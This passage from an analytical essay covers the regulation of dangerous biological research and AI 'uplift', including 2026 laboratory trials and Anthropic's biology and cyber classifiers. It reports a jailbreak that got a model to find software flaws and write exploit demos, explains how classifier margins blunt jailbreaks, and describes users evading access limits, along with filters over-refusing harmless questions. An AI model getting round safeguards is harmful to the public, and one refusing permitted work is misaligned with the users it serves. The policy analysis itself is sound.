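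Accidents then moved the debate back towards Asilomar's original concern. In 2014 staff at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as "gain of function" work. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for such work. The best argument for controlling experiments instead of papers is that redaction, though it might keep a method from a terrorist, does nothing about a virus that escapes from the laboratory that made it.

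The COVID-19 pandemic, and the suspicion that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, brought demands for more oversight. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy of May 2024 would put more studies through special review, although it was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found unusual agreement about the policy. Scientists who feared obstacles to useful research were largely optimistic, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus. His main complaint was that the public would not learn the details of the work that officials reviewed.

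The policy never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it within 120 days. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called "dangerous gain-of-function research" a threat to American lives and blamed the previous administration for weak oversight.

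In June the NIH told grantees, in a notice quoted by the University of Maine, that it would end its support for such research by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy took effect. The 120 days ran out in early September without a new policy. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the drafts, as very disappointed by the delay. The policy came out more than ten months late, by which time the temporary suspension had lasted over a year.

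### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July. It bars federal money for research on a biological agent if the research aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes closely resemble the Fink committee's list, with the addition of recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. However, the committee wanted its seven kinds of experiment reviewed, not barred from funding. Under the new policy, research that only might produce one of the outcomes can still get money if a new national review body finds that it stays outside the ban.

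Both ferret studies would almost certainly fail today because they set out to make a virus spread between mammals. The reconstruction of the 1918 virus, which the biosecurity board had unanimously voted to publish, would probably fail too.

The definition of serious consequences covers harms far smaller than Volokh's tens of thousands of deaths. It includes a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and it can include lost trade in a farm product. It also explicitly allows the harm to be an information hazard, so an official could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people would learn from it. Refusing a grant is much milder than banning a paper, since the scientist may look for other money and no one goes to prison.

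The policy is cautious about regulating publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky manuscripts, and requires scientists to describe their precautions if a journal asks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, presents the policy as not intended to impede publishing. Yet a scientist's plan for reducing risks can include "information sharing management", and an agency can make such measures a condition of the grant. This comes close to the middle category between classified and open research that Directive 189 was meant to avoid, though how close depends on what agencies write into their grants.

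Critics objected mainly to the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 policy, thought officials could apply the new one in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who wrote the information-hazards paper with Lewis, thought the new policy's purpose was to discourage infectious-disease research generally. ASM (2026), the microbiologists' society, warned that shutting down some of the categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

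Lipsitch has good reason to worry about the text. It prohibits the dangerous category outright, but a footnote to the definition says to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. It permits "potential" dangerous research after review and requires a risk plan for it, then defines that plan as *not* a plan for allowing such research. A careful scientist could read these passages several times and still not know whether to apply. The penalty for getting it wrong can include the loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life-science money, so many scientists will probably avoid any research close to what is prohibited.

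Supporters of the policy can rightly reply that the old lists missed dangerous work because they named particular pathogens, and that any rule broad enough to catch the next mousepox experiment will be somewhat vague. But the suspended projects suggest that this vagueness does harm. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, counts 40 of them, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others concerned antibodies. Stopping an experiment also means there are no results to publish later, as there are when a journal withholds a paper.

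Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to tell universities how the policy would work, although another passage in the same document allows 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still described the policy as one to watch and the flagged projects as paused. The United States had adopted a ban in principle, but in practice the projects were suspended while universities waited for detailed instructions.

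The ban does not cover privately funded research, which only Congress could stop, though universities with federal grants must report such projects each year. A group of agencies is to look into further rules, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign organisation on the government's list of concern takes part. A foreign laboratory could still submit a company-funded horsepox paper to a journal, whose editor would have little guidance beyond the 2003 statement.

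Officials are also tightening control over laboratories and materials. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar with rules covering all biological hazards, not just spliced DNA. From 13 July 2027, NIH-funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Wimmer's team and the Alberta team both began by ordering DNA from a company, so screening could stop a dangerous project even after its method has been published.

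## How much a piece of information adds

People who oppose restricting dangerous information usually argue that a criminal could have found it elsewhere or could not have used it anyway. *The Progressive* said that Morland's facts were already public, and even Judge Warren conceded that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement. Both are arguments that the information adds little to what an attacker can already do, which is sometimes true and can occasionally be measured.

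### Uplift as a difference

The usual word for this quantity is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm that a source gives beyond what other available sources would give. A simple way to express it is as a difference between two chances of success:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the person's chance of success with the source, and p₀ is his chance without it, when he can still learn from libraries, search engines and friends.

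The harm also depends on how many people would try (N) and how many victims would die each time someone succeeded (D):

expected added deaths = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

Suppose a website mentions that a common garden product is poisonous. Of the thousand people a year who want to poison somebody, nearly all already know this or could learn it from the label. Now suppose a journal publishes a new method for making a virus spread more easily. Only five groups in the world would try to use it, and they would probably fail, but a success would kill a million people. These figures are invented.

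| | Common fact | New result |
|---|---|---|
| People or groups who would try (N) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Chance of success without the source (p₀) | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with it (p₁) | 10.01% | 0.03% |
| Uplift (p₁ − p₀) | 0.01 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| Deaths per success (D) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected added deaths | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The two uplifts are nearly the same size, so almost all of the difference in harm comes from the number of deaths. Even if the new result's uplift were a hundred times smaller, it would still add ten expected deaths.

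Nobody can measure an uplift that small. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, a trial would need roughly 80,000 people in each group trying to start an epidemic. Volokh's doubts about estimating probability are well founded for disasters of this kind. Researchers instead measure uplift on harmless tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous one, then have to guess how much those parts matter.

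Uplift is often reported as a multiple, which can mislead. The new result triples the groups' chances, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The formula also treats N as fixed, although news that a method works may persuade more people to try it. And it leaves out benefits, such as protecting children whose parents learn of the danger and lock the garden product away.

### Information that is already available

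Availability reduces uplift by raising p₀. If one site takes down *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a well-known collection of bomb and drug recipes, a criminal can use another. Volokh therefore thinks any single copy of a widely available work adds little to what a criminal can already get. He cites a North Dakota law under which "ready lawful availability" from others counts in deciding whether a defendant gave a criminal substantial help.

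This argument is weak because it applies to only one copy at a time. If a hundred sites carry a recipe, deleting any one copy would change nothing, but deleting all hundred might change a good deal. The government can reply that it also prosecutes drug dealers one by one, although Volokh doubts that this approach can always work once foreign sites have copies. Availability is therefore a strong argument for leaving old bomb manuals alone, but a poor one for publishing a result that only one laboratory has.

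Publicly available information also varies in how much work it takes to find. Some facts appear at the top of a search page, while others are in old theses that only a patient reader with some training will find. Lewis and colleagues add that information can substitute for other things an attacker lacks, so it may be most useful to someone short of money or equipment.

The same argument came up early in the debate about AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) judged warnings about freely downloadable models by whether they showed a "marginal risk", meaning a danger beyond what people could already do with the internet. It faulted a 2023 paper on AI and pandemic pathogens for not making this comparison. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because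 they provided no information that wasn't already online. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes that conclusion with approval.

The commission may well have been right about the models of the time, but its reason was weak, because the chemist who read to the poisoner from a published textbook also gave him no new information.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Someone who has the information may still be unable to use it, because much practical skill is tacit. People learn it by doing and find it hard to convey in writing. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today, contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents and computer files.

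In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that building the bomb depends on tacit skill. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The two sociologists recounted in The Independent that Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent part of the craft.

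The Nth Country Experiment limits this conclusion. Its newcomers produced a plausible bomb design from library books, though they never had to build it. Tacit knowledge probably matters more for building a bomb than for designing one. A later country would also need fewer staff than Los Alamos had, because the first designers did not know that a bomb would work.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes a similar case about germ weapons. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) describes their development as slow, expensive and rarely successful on its own terms, however much a government invests. Its chapter on the Soviet programme, the largest in history, is titled "failed integration", and its chapter on the American programme is titled "scientific progress, operational failure". Her 2012 article, also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, finds the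 same obstacles in smaller programmes, including South Africa's. Secrecy makes these obstacles worse, because people who are hiding their work cannot freely share what they learn.

If she is right, an attacker who has a published method still lacks the colleagues who could teach him to use it. But success "on its own terms" is a high standard, and a weapons programme that falls short of it can still kill people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66.

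### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the apocalypse, made the best-documented attempt by a private group. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had done doctoral research in virology. In the early 1990s members sprayed large quantities of what they hoped was botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, around Tokyo. One member nearly drowned in a vat of the supposed toxin, but neither he nor anyone else seems to have fallen ill.

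*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed much of the cult's failure with biological weapons to a lack of tacit knowledge. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that a person needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chemists did make the nerve agent sarin, which the cult used in attacks that killed 20 people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

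Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, gives incompetence about as much weight as the difficulty of the task. The cult made its material in bulk without evidence that it was dangerous, and probably never had a harmful strain. Secrecy also hurt the cult. Members avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because orders might be traced, and in 1990 they dismantled their facilities for fear of a police raid. Bleek thinks so many things went wrong that correcting any one of them would not have been enough. Asahara's explanation was that the Americans had exaggerated bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

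Although other groups might have fared differently, the experience of this one eccentric cult shows that in the 1990s money and scientific training in a related field could be far from enough. Forecasters have tended to overlook this. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls an American commission's 2008 prediction that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. No biological attack caused mass casualties in that time, but a lack of people who wanted to carry one out may explain this just as well as a lack of skill.

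Some of Aum's failures came from poor technique, and no book could have prevented them. Others were errors of judgement that an experienced colleague might have pointed out in conversation, and a chatbot can offer some of the same advice.

### Skills that become easier

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people can put more of a skill into words than was once thought, which would make the need for skill a weaker barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate.

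The Norwegian is a weak example for biology because he was doing chemistry, which Danzig considered closer to following a recipe. The conversations with the models are more relevant, but they show only that the models can describe the work. It is unclear whether a beginner could then do it.

Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, includes an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran the program for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA. In *LabApprentice* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and other instruments, although people still worked at the bench. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND found that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialist biological design software, which they think could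 reduce the expertise needed to use it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that technology removes the barrier. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised, she said that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create. *LabApprentice* needed people at the bench, which gives her view some support, though that need may not last.

### What a model adds to a library

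A library's readers must find and apply the facts themselves. Like the poisoner's chemist, a large language model (the kind of AI behind most chatbots) can gather facts scattered across hundreds of papers and adapt them to the user's equipment and level of knowledge. It can also answer follow-up questions and often suggest why something went wrong.

The strongest objection to the argument from availability is that a model can gather the information. A compilation adds little for the expert adversary Quist had in mind, but a model can select the relevant information for a non-expert.

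Follow-up questions and troubleshooting matter more for tacit knowledge. A laboratory supervisor passes on part of what he knows by talking, with comments such as "that looks wrong" or "do it again, but slower". A model can supply some of this if the user describes or photographs what he sees. But it can't practise for him, and it makes mistakes that a novice may not notice.

### The laboratory trial

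Two studies published in February 2026 were designed to measure how much such help adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease.

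The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that screen out hazardous requests. Both groups received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

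The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded at all three, a difference well within chance. No individual task showed a significant difference either. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also got further through the work, and were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps.

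The models may still have helped despite this result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

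One of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation group METR, suggested that such trials may understate what models can do because many people are slow to learn how to use them. In this trial, 40% of the participants given AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine (METR, 2026). But the trial also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

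The trial also counts against the argument from tacit knowledge. More than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to grow cells within weeks, a skill people were thought to learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so video may convey much of what a written method leaves out. Participants did far worse than expected at assembling DNA, even though it depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials, which is largely explicit knowledge. The models often got these choices wrong.

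### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked at a computer. The 57 participants worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and most did a single long task, either with AI or without.

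Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it is larger than the roughly 3.5-fold rise in accuracy. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts with the internet but no AI scored 22.2%.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so some of the gain probably came from copying answers. Participants mostly valued the models for explaining concepts and finding information, but the researchers' analysis suggests that correcting major errors did more to raise scores. In one task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and those without AI scored 58.2%, against 53.4% for those with it. Much of the models' value in other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right source, although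 an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable.

### Why the results differ

A model can produce the whole answer to a written problem, but in a laboratory a novice has to carry out every instruction, and a mistake may set the work back by days. The laboratory trial also required success at three tasks. If the tasks were independent, someone with an even chance at each would complete all three only one time in eight.

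The studies' results are closer than their headlines suggest if uplift is measured as a difference rather than a multiple. AI raised accuracy on the computer problems by about 12 percentage points, from 5%, and success at growing cells by 13.5 points, from 55%, though the laboratory increase could still be due to chance. As multiples, these increases are about 3.5 and 1.25. But neither study measured the probability that anyone could carry out an attack, which the formula requires.

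The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that both groups expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. They presumably thought that laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles. Both groups had overestimated how many people would complete the 2025 trial, so their figure is a rough guess.

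### Newer models and more skilled users

Both studies used models from 2025, which are now well out of date. METR called for a new laboratory trial every six months, and put the cost of the first at $1.9 million. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review from September, includes none in its discussion of uplift. AI companies' own tests have mostly concerned written plans. So the best public evidence about beginners in a laboratory is more than a year old.

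Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because Chan and colleagues think that users with some university training in biology may gain more. Such users can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Organised groups can pool their skills, while a state programme may gain little in relative terms because it already has experts. The formula therefore needs a separate calculation for each type of user. A small uplift among a few trained people could add more expected deaths than uplift among many novices, most of whom have almost no chance of success.

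Security specialists still worry mainly that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled people and states. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw this as the chief threat. Of those surveyed, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Yet two of the five cases of possible biological misuse Anthropic published that September involved researchers who wanted help making dangerous viruses more dangerous. Five cases noticed by one company are a small sample, but those two users already had the training that the novices in Boston lacked.

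## How AI developers widened and narrowed their limits

In 2025 Anthropic's limits on what its models would explain about biology were still close to the old exception for mass killing. With Claude Opus 4, the company introduced safeguards "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the early biology filters were meant mainly to keep novices from recreating known biological weapons. The company gave up that narrow rule in June 2026 and has moved the boundary several times since.

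| Date | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (Opus 4) | Weapons tasks blocked | No blocking filter |
| June 2026 (Fable 5) | Most questions go to a weaker model | So do requests to find or exploit software flaws |
| July 2026 | Unchanged | Filter also catches more routine coding |
| August 2026 | Health and school questions allowed, professional research still diverted | Unchanged |
| September 2026 (Fable 5.1) | Unchanged | Finding flaws allowed, exploiting them still diverted |

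### Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. The older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered questions about biology or chemistry instead, and users saw a notice about the switch. A small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity limits lifted. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, said Fable limited its users "in an unprecedented way".

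In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow selection of weapons questions was enough. One of its two reasons was that well-resourced groups might use its models for very risky biological research. Such a group has little need to ask for the recipe of a known weapon. It can ask the questions that any virologist asks, which a filter for weapons requests will let through.

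The other reason was that the models had become better at real scientific work. As evidence, Anthropic described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry genes into a patient's cells. Researchers alter the virus's outer shell to improve the therapy, but some alterations stop the shell from assembling. The models had to predict the effect of alterations that Dyno Therapeutics had made but not yet published. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this, yet Mythos-class models did better than protein language models, which are AI systems that specialise in such tasks.

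The result is impressive, but predicting shell assembly is far from building a weapon. Anthropic calls it the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Someone who can predict which shells will assemble still has to make a virus, and most of the novices in the Boston trial failed at that step. Still, the test shows that a general model can do part of a specialist's job without special training. That is enough to support a claim of uncertainty, which is all Anthropic claimed in June.

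Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) made a stronger claim, that the company's assessments showed Fable could give a malicious user "significant uplift". In September the company again described the evidence as uncertain. This weaker claim fits better with the lack of laboratory trials on newer models.

### The safety margin

A classifier learns from examples that its developers have sorted using written rules. In effect, it places each request somewhere between clearly harmless and clearly harmful, and the developers choose where blocking begins. Anthropic blocks harmful and dual-use requests, plus some requests that are very likely harmless. It calls this last group the safety margin.

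The margin allows for mistakes. If blocking began exactly where harm begins, a classifier that misjudged a dangerous request even slightly would let it through. The margin also gives some protection against "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks get answers only slightly beyond the point where blocking begins, and with a wide margin, most of those answers are harmless.

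In a hypothetical example with invented figures, users ask a million biology questions, of which 100 would help someone build a weapon. A narrow filter blocks 90 of the dangerous questions and 10,000 harmless ones. A wide filter blocks 99 of the dangerous questions and 300,000 harmless ones. The wide filter therefore blocks about 32,000 more harmless questions for each additional dangerous one it stops. That may be justified if one of those nine additional questions could lead to an epidemic, but it almost certainly isn't if the worst outcome is a stolen password. With either filter, nearly all the blocked questions are harmless, which is unavoidable when dangerous ones are so rare.

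Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. That average is a poor guide to how often biologists were switched, because it includes programmers whose sessions never involve biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic was advertising the model's drug discovery abilities while withholding them from nearly all drug researchers.

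The main argument for the wide setting was that waiting for a more precise classifier would have been worse. Anthropic says the wait would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, for programmers and lawyers as well as biologists. Blocked users still got an answer from a good older model. Anthropic could also correct excessive blocking later, as Judge Warren had said of wrongly silencing a magazine, and did correct much of it within two months.

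### The June export controls

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted the models as exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, could access Fable or Mythos. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

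The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers close to zero uplift over what weaker models already offered.

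Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is specific enough for others to check. The company also says government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

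The best argument for intervening relied on Anthropic's own judgement that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, which the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out. Fable is the same model behind a filter, so if people could easily get past the filter, releasing Fable would amount to releasing Mythos. That is a good reason to test the filter thoroughly, but the Amazon finding was weak evidence that the filter had failed.

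The legal basis was also thin. The Commerce Department cited its power over emerging technologies and the risk that Chinese, Russian or other military-intelligence services might obtain the models, but the licence rule applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for that, or for treating a model itself as controlled technology. The department had told companies for years that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The encryption rules of the 1990s at least concerned code that crossed a border, whereas Fable stayed on its owner's computers and users abroad received only its answers.

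On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence rule for Mythos but did not mention Fable. For a few days, some American organisations could therefore use Mythos, while nobody could use Fable, the version with more safeguards. This makes sense only if access depended mainly on who the user was.

The government ended the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that, after an evaluation of "the diversion risks", the controls in the June letter "are withdrawn". Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* gives the same date. An American customer with staff in Canada had sued, but the courts had little time to test the government's theory because the controls lasted only eighteen days.

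Fable came back on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity filter. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also caught more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that many other models would do, so the limit widened that summer mainly because officials were alarmed. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that any filter could separate offensive from defensive skill so finely, since the model needs much the same ability for both. He argued that a developer could be sure of stopping offensive use only by removing much of Fable's ability to code.

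Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google then began to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it takes the user far beyond what existing tools allow, works for many kinds of attack, needs little skill to turn into an attack, or is easy to find. The first criterion is essentially uplift, and by that measure alone, the finding that led to Fable's shutdown would have scored very low.

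### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology filter. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the old filter had become a running joke, and that one observer said Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". For the new filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and outside experts, describing the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. People could again ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and homework.

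The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, and questions about them now went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that this left Fable unusable for professional biology and drug development. It defended the choice with examples of how closely legitimate and harmful uses overlap. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from parts of a snake venom that make human blood pressure collapse.

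The 85% therefore went mostly to patients and students. The people with the most to gain from a model that outperforms experts got very little, which is understandable because they could also do the most harm with it.

### Verifying the user

Anthropic checks who professionals are before adjusting its limits for them. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which *Made with Fable 5.1* presented in September, lets approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 with limits designed for professional research. The model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed this access with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. A parallel Cyber Verification Program serves people who defend computer systems.

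OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with good purposes. Selected institutions that already have contracts with OpenAI can apply, and the company reviews their biosafety, security and intended use. Those it accepts get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse.

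These programmes limit access to approved users, as the editors of *Science* and *Nature* had wanted to do for the H5N1 papers in 2012. A company can also revoke access quickly by closing an account, which would not have been possible once a reader had a paper's methods section and could forward it to anyone.

Developers and governments again have to decide whom to trust abroad. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations at launch, though Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others. A virologist in Vietnam who studies bird flu in local poultry may need the model as much as anyone in Boston, but her access depends on a foreign company and a foreign government.

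Safeguards of this kind also involve more monitoring of users. Libraries, by contrast, generally do not keep a transcript of what each reader looked up and why. When Anthropic launched Fable, it began keeping all conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, including those of business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data. In September it announced a system in which business customers store the records themselves.

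### Five cases

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 shows why the company wanted to know who its users were. It describes five cases in which scientists, or services acting for them, used Claude for biology that could support a weapon. All of these users came from places where Anthropic does not offer its models, or hid who they were. The company withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

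In May a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The company banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The service later used more permissive models for questions that Claude would have refused.

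Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest models, which the company judged had provided mainly clerical help. The plan resembled Fouchier and Kawaoka's work, which was respectable science in 2012, and this researcher's purpose may have been respectable too.

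The filters let the other three projects through. One user had Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but knowing what the gene does is just as useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen that function. Another researcher catalogued venom toxins and built a system for optimising them, with the declared goal of developing painkillers. A third user redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. That instruction may be a sign of guilt, but many scientists are vague about unpublished work, and Anthropic left out the same sort of detail for its own reasons.

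The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes an outside expert, Klein, as saying, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein was still concerned that a military institution was doing such work. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who had read the report before publication, thought it gave real-world support to fears that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI.

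The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Scientists in a country without legal access to Claude must hide their location to use it, whatever they are working on, so hiding it is weak evidence about their purpose. When Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. The company banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on location, so it did not have to prove a harmful purpose, and it probably could not have.

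Anthropic draws the broader conclusion that a classifier cannot reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical work. Even the user may not know what the work is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so a perfect judge of their intentions would have cleared them. Anthropic therefore thinks that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

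The cases support the company's first reason for the June limits, that the old filters targeted the wrong people. The company had found or banned four of the five by May, just before it launched Fable. The cases give less support to the idea that blocking stops such work. The bird-flu researcher did have to settle for weaker help, which is a real achievement, but the chikungunya project continued, partly with other companies' models.

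### Hacking and copying

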